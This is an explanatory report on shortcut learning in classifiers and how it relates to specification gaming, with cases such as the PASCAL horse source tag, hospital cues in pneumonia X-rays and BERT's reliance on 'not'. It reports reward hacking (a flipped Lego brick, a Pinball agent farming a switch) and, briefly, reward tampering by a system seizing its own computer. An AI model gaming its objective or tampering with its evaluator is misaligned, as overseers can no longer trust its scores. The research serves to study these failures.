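# Shortcut learning in supervised classifiers and what it shows about specification gaming

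## What is fixed when a classifier is trained, and what is a shortcut?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model reaches right answers by using a cue its designers did not intend it to use. For example, an image classifier may label cows correctly when they stand on grass but miss a cow on a beach, because cows in the training photographs nearly always appeared with grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped such cases from image recognition, language processing and other fields under this name and treated them as symptoms of one underlying problem.

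Specification gaming is a related failure, known mostly from agents that learn by trial and error. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the term for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. When the objective is a reward, many researchers call this *reward hacking*. Shortcut learning and specification gaming are both forms of proxy failure, in which a system does well on a measured quantity, the proxy, but fails at the goal it stands in for, which the designers cannot measure directly.

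An agent can affect its later rewards by changing its surroundings. A classifier trained on a fixed set of labelled pictures cannot change the pictures, the labels or the formula used to score it, so any proxy failure it shows must have a cause other than influence over its scoring.

### Supervised classification

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one of a fixed set of categories. In supervised learning, its makers start from training examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, each pairing an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. Nobody writes down the rule that connects inputs to labels. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) give one reason in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*: no known list of rules covers every combination of pixels that people read as a handwritten four. Instead, the makers choose a family of functions $h(x; w)$,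 where $w$ is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and search for values of $w$ that make the function's answers agree with the labels.

The search needs a measure of disagreement, called the loss, which for classifiers is usually cross-entropy. The classifier assigns a probability to every category, and its loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Counting mistakes would be more direct, but the count usually stays the same when the weights change slightly, so it doesn't indicate which way to move them. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls such smoother losses surrogates for the error count.

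Training then proceeds by gradient descent. In its simplest stochastic form, the algorithm picks one example $i_k$ at random, computes the gradient of the loss on that example (the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest), and takes a small step of size $\alpha_k$ the opposite way:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha_k \nabla_w\, \ell\big(h(x_{i_k}; w_k),\, y_{i_k}\big)$$

Repeated many times, these steps tend to lower the average loss over the training examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk.

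A classifier can easily achieve low empirical risk without being useful. Bottou and colleagues describe a function that stores every training example, returns the stored label for any stored input, and answers arbitrarily otherwise. It makes no training errors but is useless on new inputs. Practitioners guard against this by shuffling and splitting their data. They fit the weights on a training set, choose between candidate models on a validation set, and keep a test set to make a final estimate of how well the chosen model will do on unseen examples. Because the split is random, training and test examples come from the same distribution. If the draws are also independent, the test set is independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

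Both sets are samples that stand in for a larger quantity, the expected loss over all the examples that might turn up:

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x; w),\, y)\big]$$

$P$ is the distribution of examples, which fixes how often each input occurs and which label goes with it. The weights $w$ appear in this formula only inside $h$, so changing them changes the classifier's answers, and therefore the loss on each example, but not the examples, their frequencies or their labels. In this report, a training setup has a *fixed loss* when the loss function, the labels and the distribution of examples do not depend on the model's outputs.

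### The objective of a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learning trains an agent that acts in a sequence of steps. At each step $t$ the agent finds itself in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, which it draws from its policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The whole run of states and actions is a trajectory, $\tau$. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as

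$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $H$ the length of the episode and $\gamma$ a factor that discounts later rewards. This too is an average of a score over a distribution. But the policy now sits in the distribution itself. A different policy means different trajectories, and the reward function grades whatever trajectories the policy brings about.

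The two kinds of system therefore improve in different ways. Since $P$ does not depend on $w$, the gradient of $R(w)$ is the average of the gradients on single examples, and each training step can treat its example as fixed. In the policy-gradient method that Levine and colleagues set out for $J$, an update raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than a baseline and lowers the probability of actions that led to less. The method never takes the derivative of the reward function, so it improves only by making well-rewarded trajectories more common.

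If the agent's episode lasts only one step, most of the contrast between the two objectives disappears. The starting state is drawn from $d_0$, which does not depend on the policy. The agent takes one action, receives one reward and stops. If the state is an image, the action is a category and the reward is 1 for the correct label, this is a classification problem. The main difference between the two objectives is therefore the transition term $T$, through which an action helps determine the agent's next state.

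### Three kinds of influence

An *influence channel* is any route by which a model's outputs change the inputs, labels or evaluator that later determine its score. The most common channel runs through the inputs. For example, when a robot arm pushes a brick, the brick is in a different place at the next step. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Their running example is a content recommendation system scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. The second method changes $P(x)$, the mix of inputs.

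A recommender can also change what a user likes. The input, the user, is the same as before, but the correct prediction has changed, so the recommender has influenced the labels, $P(y \mid x)$. An agent may even interfere with the evaluator. Krakovna and colleagues note that every task specification exists physically somewhere, as a reward function stored on a computer or as preferences in a person's head, and that an agent acting in the real world could tamper with it. They call this reward tampering. One of their examples is a hypothetical traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. A more extreme example is a very advanced system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value.

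Most agents collect their own experience, so they influence the data they later train on. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, a study of robotic grasping, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) contrast this with supervised learning, where the dataset is typically fixed. In their setting, the quality of the policy affects the data it trains on next. Levine and colleagues classify reinforcement learning methods by how they collect data. An online learner updates on data that its current policy has just gathered, an off-policy learner keeps a store of experience from all its earlier policies, and an offline learner uses a dataset that some other policy collected once and does not interact with the environment until training is over. Offline training stops the policy from influencing its training data, but it does not turn $J$ into a fixed loss, because the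 policy will produce its own trajectories once deployed.

A classifier with a fixed loss has none of these channels. At step $k$, a random number generator picks the example independently of $w_k$. The training code reads the input and label from disk unchanged. The loss is a formula in that code with two arguments, the classifier's output and the stored label. After the update, the dataset contains the same $n$ pairs as before. The outputs affect later training only through the size and direction of each step, and a step changes only the classifier.

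This holds as long as the i.i.d. assumption does. Krueger and colleagues note that in theory the assumption rules out shifts in the data caused by the supervised learning system itself, but that in practice such shifts often remain possible, for instance when a system keeps learning while in use or when its predictions change the world that later data describe (performative prediction).

### A fixed reward function is not a fixed loss

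Specification gaming can occur even when the agent has no access to its reward function, as the standard example shows. Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the agent learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. They therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps: up to 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick and 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, compared with 1 for stacking it. In describing the 0.25 reward, they say that a brick can only be at that height if the arm is holding it.

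Finding rewards that worked took several attempts. In one version the agent flipped the brick over, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on it. In another it did not stack the brick at all, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. Krakovna and colleagues explain that in the flipping case, the reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. Lifting the brick onto the blue one raises that face, but turning it upside down on the table also does so and is much easier.

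The reward function, which maps states to numbers, stayed the same throughout training. It assigned a high number to an upturned brick even before the agent had turned one over. The agent reached states that scored high even though the bricks were not stacked, and it did so without tampering with the evaluator. A fixed loss requires more than a fixed reward function does, because the distribution of examples must also stay the same.

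A classifier can be put in a comparable position. Suppose it has to sort photographs into "stacked" and "not stacked", and in every training photograph the underside of the red brick is high exactly when the brick sits on the blue one. The rule "the underside is high" would give a perfect training score. The classifier might well learn this rule, and it would then misclassify a photograph of an upturned brick. But it could not turn a brick over itself. Upturned bricks appear in its training data only if a person puts them there, and without them its training score does not depend on how it would classify them.

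### Four nested sets of rules

The wrong rule in that example fits every photograph the classifier was trained on. Geirhos and colleagues, who count reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning, place such rules in a scheme of four nested sets. They illustrate the scheme with a toy problem in which a network has to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon.

The outermost set contains all possible decision rules, most of which solve nothing. For example, "Answer *star* whenever there is a white pixel" is useless because both shapes contain white pixels. A smaller set within it contains the rules that classify the training images correctly. Some of these, such as a memorised list of the pictures, fail on new images from the same source and are called overfitting solutions. A still smaller set contains the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. For the stars and moons there are at least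 three: going by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), and going by where the object appears on the canvas. An i.i.d. test cannot tell these three apart, but an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test can, because its examples come from a systematically different distribution. If the tester varies the size of the objects at random, the pixel-counting rule fails, and if the tester varies their position, the location rule fails. The innermost set contains the intended solution, here classification by shape, which keeps working under such changes. A *shortcut* is a rule that does well on the training data and on an i.i.d. test set but fails where the intended rule would succeed.

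To see which rule a network would learn, Geirhos and colleagues made 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. They trained a fully connected network, in which each first-layer unit has a separate weight for every pixel, with ordinary cross-entropy loss for five passes over the data. The network reached 100% accuracy in training and also did well on new images that kept the shapes in the same quarters. Its accuracy fell to 51.0% on 2,000 test images in which stars and moons could appear anywhere.

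That score is close to what a pure location rule would get, since an object placed at random lands in its usual quarters about half the time, but guessing would get the same score. The good results on new images with objects in the old positions rule out a network that had merely memorised its training set. One could test the location rule more strictly by dividing the randomised images according to where the object fell. A network using the rule would classify almost all the images that follow the training pattern correctly and get almost all those that reverse it wrong. Such a rule is easy to compute by adding up the brightness of two quarters and subtracting that of the other two, without any concept of a star.

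In the second arm of the experiment, a convolutional network was trained on the same images with the same loss. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, and this one then averaged their responses over the whole canvas, which discards most of the information about position. It scored 100% both in training and on the randomised test. The two networks had learned different rules but had identical training accuracy, so that score could not be used to tell them apart. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the design of the convolutional network keeps it from taking the location shortcut. It may still not have learned shape, because the stars were still larger than the moons in the randomised test, and a network that responded to the number of white pixels would also have scored 100%. An out-of-distribution test exposes only shortcuts that depend on what the tester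 has changed.

Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one the optimiser will find.

### Why a shortcut is not overfitting

People sometimes describe both failures as poor generalisation, but they occur at different points, and a small piece of bookkeeping shows where. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* splits the expected loss of a model into its training loss plus the gap between the two. If the designers care about some other distribution $Q$, such as pictures in which stars and moons may be anywhere, the same device gives

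$$R_Q = R_{\text{train}} + \big(R_P - R_{\text{train}}\big) + \big(R_Q - R_P\big)$$

An overfitted model does worse on fresh examples from $P$ than on those it trained on, which makes the first bracket large. A shortcut leaves that bracket near zero and makes the second one large. The fully connected network's error rate, used here in place of loss, was 0 on the training images, close to 0 on new images of the same kind, and 0.49 on the randomised ones.

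Held-out data measure the first bracket very well. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate of an already trained classifier on $n$ i.i.d. test examples lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\eta)/2n}$ of its true error rate on $P$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. For 2,000 test images and 95% confidence, that is about 3 percentage points. As $n$ grows, the estimate converges to the error under $P$, but the inequality does not bound the error under $Q$. The location rule would score perfectly even on a test set of a billion stars and moons in their usual quarters. More training data of the same kind would not help either, because the location rule would fit all of it. Geirhos and colleagues observe that real datasets also keep their systematic biases as they grow.

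Supervised learning therefore uses two proxies. The training loss stands in for the expected loss on $P$, which in turn stands in for what the designers want. Statistical theory covers the first substitution extensively, but shortcuts arise from the second.

### The part that intention plays

Nothing in the stars-and-moons images shows that shape is the feature a classifier should use. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and the out-of-distribution test depends on the beholder too. One could train a network on natural images and test it on white noise. The distribution would change, but there would be no intended answers to score the results against.

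The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines shortcuts relative to a task. Some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey's example is a set of photographs of waterbirds, mostly over water, and landbirds, mostly over land. The background is spurious if the task is to classify the birds by their own characteristics, but relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat, in which case the birds' appearance is spurious. A model that used only the background would be taking a shortcut on the first task and solving the second as intended, with the same weights and outputs.

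In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, whatever a model's designers intended. By this definition, the correlation between the height of the tides and the brightness of the night is spurious, because both depend on the moon and neither causes the other. Yet a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well, and nobody might object to it. Bell and Wang found that machine learning researchers seldom use this definition; in a first reading of 65 papers, very few relied on causal definitions. They instead found four grounds for objecting to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to carry over to unseen data, a person would not use it, or using it does harm. A correlation can be objectionable on one of these grounds and not on another. In medicine, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, one may want a system that improves on human performance,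 and then a cue is not objectionable just because no doctor would use it.

Attempts at a sharper definition continue. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature in the field. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which deals with predicting how well an algorithm will perform on a given problem, proposes one in terms of probability. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and requires that

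$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}$$

By this definition, a spurious feature adds information about the label during training, beyond what the core feature provides, but adds none in deployment. The definition suits noisy problems, where the core feature leaves some uncertainty that another feature can reduce. It does not suit the stars and moons example, where shape completely determines the label. Location adds no further information there, even in training, so it does not count as spurious, although the network relied on it. The definition also still depends on intention, because someone has to decide which conditions count as deployment.

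Specification gaming also depends on what the designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues place the upturned Lego brick on the same spectrum as move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which astonished Go experts. They know of no objective way to separate undesirable novel solutions from desirable ones. They add that flipping the brick is a good sign for a researcher who only wants to find out whether a learning algorithm can discover high-scoring behaviour.

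## What did the Clever Hans cases find?

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been reacting to small, unintentional movements that people made when he reached the right number. A *Clever Hans predictor* is a model whose correct answers likewise depend on a cue unrelated to the task as people understand it.

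Pfungst found the cue by changing what the horse could see, and could not have found it by counting correct answers. The best evidence about classifiers comes from the same kind of test.

### A source tag on horse photographs

The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the small-scale patterns in eight regions of an image and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL photographs. Their test scores for horses were almost equal. On average precision, which measures how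 well a classifier ranks images with the object above images without it, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5% and the network 81.6%.

To find out what each classifier responded to, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method takes the classifier's output for one image and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, each unit $i$ that feeds into it receives a part proportional to its contribution $z_{ij}$:

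$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

At the end every pixel has a score, and the scores add up to the classifier's output. Researchers usually display them as a heatmap.

The network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's were often brightest in the lower left corner. Some pictures had a line of text there naming their source, an online collection of horse photographs. About a fifth of the horse images had this tag, in both the training and test sets. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tag.

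When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Across the test set, this classifier also recognised horses in a considerably larger share of the horse photographs with the tag than of those without it, while the network did not.

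The tag cannot account for the whole score, because four fifths of the horse images lacked it. Many of the untagged images came from show-jumping events, where the classifier relied on the wooden hurdles. It recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower half of the picture, so a boat that covered the water counted as evidence against "boat". It classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

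### How much a heatmap proves

The heatmaps led to the discovery of the tag, but they are weaker evidence than the edits. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such maps can distinguish a cue a model has learned to use from one that is merely conspicuous. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped to predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, and in the third, it appeared on none. They then made heatmaps for watermarked and clean copies of the test images with five methods, including LRP with the settings Lapuschkin and colleagues had used.

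All five methods assigned high importance to the watermark, whichever version a network had trained on, even if that version contained no watermarks. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model.

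The networks did differ in their test scores, which Clark and colleagues measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Networks trained with the predictive watermark scored 0.92 on new pictures of the same kind but only 0.79 when cats and dogs were equally likely to have the watermark. Networks trained with the evenly spread watermark scored 0.89 on both sets of pictures.

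Testing a classifier on edited images can also mislead. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.85 on the set in which most dogs had a watermark. An unfamiliar mark can lower a classifier's accuracy even if the classifier never learned to use it as a cue, so a drop after an edit is weak evidence of a shortcut unless it is compared with the drop in networks trained without the mark.

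The horse experiment holds up well by this standard. Adding the tag made the classifier answer "horse" specifically, and removing the tag made it stop giving that answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate these edits with only a few pictures, but their comparison of tagged and untagged horses covers the whole test set. The deep network's heatmap also did not respond to the tag, so in this case the maps differed between a model that used the cue and one that did not.

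### Sorting heatmaps, and a cue in the padding

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups so that a person only has to inspect a few from each. SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks it to a coarse grid and links it to the most similar heatmaps. These links form a graph, and the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian indicate the number of groups. For example, a graph in four separate pieces has exactly four eigenvalues equal to zero. If a few links join the pieces, the four smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the next is clearly larger.

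SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures for the Fisher vector classifier: pictures in which the classifier responded to a horse and rider, pictures with hurdles, upright pictures with the tag, and wide pictures with the tag. The two tagged groups differ only in where the tag falls on the grid, so different groups can reflect the same rule.

SpRAy also found a cue in the deep network, which had looked sound until then. The network accepts only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had extended each photograph by repeating the pixels along its border. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue bands above and below the picture. Some aeroplane heatmaps were bright in those bands. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

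They tested the cue by changing the bands. Mirroring the picture into them, filling them with a random colour, or cropping the photograph to a square all lowered the average aeroplane score, and random noise lowered it most. Sky-blue bands lowered it much less than bands of a random colour did. Photographs without an aeroplane got a higher aeroplane score with bands of a suitable plain colour than with the other treatments. These results show that the network used the bands as a shortcut, but other measurements suggest that it still relied mostly on the aeroplanes themselves.

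### The Pinball agent

The same paper examines a deep network trained by reinforcement learning to play the Atari game Video Pinball, with the game score as its reward. The network scored higher than human players. A pinball player normally uses two flippers to keep the ball from falling out the bottom, and may also nudge the table a little. Too much nudging triggers a "tilt", which penalises the player. The network steered the ball entirely by nudging, gently enough to avoid a tilt, and the heatmaps showed almost no response to the flippers.

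The agent first moved the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. Then it moved the ball to the top left and nudged it back and forth over a scoring switch. The game did not limit how often the switch could award points. In a recorded session of about 95 seconds, the agent spent roughly 30% of the time on the first stage and half on the second, until it lost control of the ball and had to start again.

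Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that exploiting any available game mechanism is a rational way to raise the score, but that a real pinball machine would probably tilt after a few strong pushes. They group the agent's nudging with the classifiers' use of the source tag and the padding, as behaviour that ordinary performance measures do not reveal. The agent, however, could influence the situations in which it scored, and it did so by putting the ball beside the switch and keeping it there. The classifiers had no influence over their images, because people had put the tag and the padding there.

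### Pneumonia and the hospital

In medical imaging, the cue is often the place where an image was taken. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

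A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The cause is clearer from its scores within each hospital, which were only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Its higher score on the combined set came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, which doesn't help identify who is ill within either hospital. Zech and colleagues also found that a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the combined set.

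A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital. Because this network was not the one that diagnosed pneumonia, its results show only that the information was available.

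To test whether diagnostic networks used a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
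|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about the diagnosis, the network did equally well on the combined set and the Indiana data. As the hospital became more informative, the score on the combined set rose, but the Indiana score did not improve. The decline in the last column is less certain than the rise in the third, because the Indiana data contain only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals are wide.

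This experiment is more convincing than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could have other causes. All the Indiana patients were outpatients, for example, while most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines used for people too ill to go to the radiology department. The labelling at Mount Sinai was also more liberal, since a scan counted as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

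### COVID-19 in two collections of X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many of these groups had trained their networks on one collection of only COVID-19 patients combined with another that contained none, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They trained networks as the earlier groups had and tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The networks lost half of their predictive performance, and smaller networks lost as much. The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive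 only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so it is unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see.

Heatmaps highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the images and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative collection lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, changed the output significantly less, so unfamiliar edits alone do not explain the effect. The swaps do not measure how much of a network's accuracy depended on the markers. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds.

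A test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut if the cue is present there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in the training data and the Spanish data, so some of the performance that the networks kept on the Spanish data may also have come from shortcuts. They conclude that genuine signs of the disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance.

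Careful data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect particular differences between positive and negative images. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists compiled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. The result covers only those two properties, so a dataset without these differences could still contain other cues, such as the markers.

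### Cancer biomarkers

A 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, led by Muhammad Dawood and Fayyaz Minhas, found cues that are part of the disease, whereas the cues in the cases so far had no medical meaning. The study examined models that predict biomarkers, such as mutations in a particular gene, from microscope images of tumours. Doctors use biomarkers to choose treatments, and an image is cheaper than a genetic test. The study covered breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer, in 8,221 patients according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026).

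Mutations in the gene BRAF, for example, often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a separate feature of some tumours. University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* explains that a model can therefore predict many BRAF mutations correctly by recognising MSI, without detecting any effect of the mutation itself. To test for this, the researchers assessed the models within groups of patients who shared the suspected cue, such as those with MSI-positive tumours. The models couldn't use that cue to tell patients within a group apart, and their accuracy fell substantially.

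Scoring a model within one group of patients follows the same reasoning as scoring a pneumonia model within a single hospital. It needs no edited images, which is useful because nobody can edit MSI into an image of a tumour. But it is less decisive than an edit, since patients in one group may also be more alike in other ways and so harder for any model to separate. The researchers also compared the models with tumour grade, which pathologists already assess. For certain biomarkers, the models scored just over 80%, while grade alone gave about 75%.

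Unlike a source tag, MSI is associated with BRAF mutations beyond a single set of slides, so a model that uses it may work well for research or for deciding whom to test first. But it would give the wrong result for a patient who has only one of the two, and that patient could receive the wrong treatment.

### The word "not"

Text contains such cues too. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a test in which each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, only one of which connects the reason to the claim. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, answered up to 77% of the items correctly, three percentage points below the average for people without training in the task.

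Niven and Kao found that the correct assumption contained the word "not" more often than the wrong one. In 64% of the items, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and choosing that one gave the right answer 61% of the time. When they removed the claims and reasons, BERT still scored up to 71%, although nobody could judge an argument from the assumptions alone. They then added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer reversed. Each assumption was now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone could not predict the answer. After training on this version, BERT scored at most 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Almost all of its earlier success had come from the cues, whereas the deep network had used both aeroplanes and padding.

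Niven and Kao worked out what to look for by studying the dataset themselves. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step. A language model reads unlabeled samples of the training text and proposes surface patterns, each written as short code that tests whether a text has the pattern. The method keeps a pattern only if statistical tests find that it is associated with a label, and find the same association in a separate part of the data. In the MNLI dataset, for example, a classifier must decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if it contains the word "never".

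That figure describes the dataset, so it can't show whether a classifier uses the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore had another language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern but keep the relation between the sentences, and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. They confirmed that BERT used nine of ten candidate patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same pairs, used six. The patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa. In a separate experiment on review sentiment, they found no pattern that the classifiers relied on, even though some were associated with the labels.

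A classifier thus may or may not use a spurious correlation in the data. One weakness of the method is that, by default, a single rewrite removes all the confirmed patterns in a text, so part of the effect credited to one pattern may belong to another.

### Cues learned without labels

The classifiers above all trained on labels, which may have led them to the cue. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same failure in models that train without task labels. These models turn an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other people use to build classifiers. A flaw in one representation can therefore affect many classifiers.

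In their first example, Kauffmann and colleagues took PubMedCLIP, a model already trained on a large collection of medical images, and trained a small classifier on its representations of X-rays to detect COVID-19. The X-rays came from NIH and from the web collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used. Averaged over the two classes, the classifier's accuracy was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but within the web collection it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the people who did not have it. Kauffmann and colleagues used a version of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 patients, the similarity came from text printed on both X-rays.

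That finding rests on heatmaps and a comparison of subgroups, but Kauffmann and colleagues also ran a more direct test on CLIP, a general model that learns by matching images with their captions. A classifier built on CLIP distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy. Its heatmaps suggested that it used a logo in the corner of some pictures of garbage trucks. When the researchers inserted a logo into every test image, accuracy fell to 80.5%, while an ordinary supervised network was generally more stable.

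Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, did not use the logo. They learn by matching differently cropped versions of the same picture, and on photographs of fish they responded mostly to the people holding them. When tested only on images containing people, SimCLR's accuracy at telling 16 kinds of fish apart fell from 82.2% to 78.6%, and Barlow Twins' fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the differences between the models more to the learning methods than to the data. Text often helps to match a picture with its caption, and a person in the centre is enough to match two crops.

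These experiments still use some labels. People wrote CLIP's captions, and the truck, fish and COVID-19 classifiers all used labels in their final stage. Without a label for "garbage truck", the logo would have had no right answer to predict. The labels determined which features looked useful, out of those the representation had made easy for the final classifier to use.

Their last case comes closer to using no labels. A simple detector of manufacturing faults, which they call D2Neighbors, stores pictures of sound products and scores a new picture by its squared pixel-by-pixel distance from the most similar ones. A large distance indicates a fault. The detector did well on five kinds of product, with an F1 score (which combines missed faults and false alarms) of 0.92. But part of the distance came from fine detail in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues then shrank the pictures with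 a different method, which improved image quality and smoothed away this detail. The distances became smaller, and the share of faulty products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

D2Neighbors gives every pixel the same weight in its distance formula, whether or not the pixel belongs to the product. Background detail therefore affected its score even though no label had linked that detail to faults. An unintended cue can enter a score through the designer's choice of formula as well as through labels.

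## Are image classifiers biased towards texture, and is that a shortcut?

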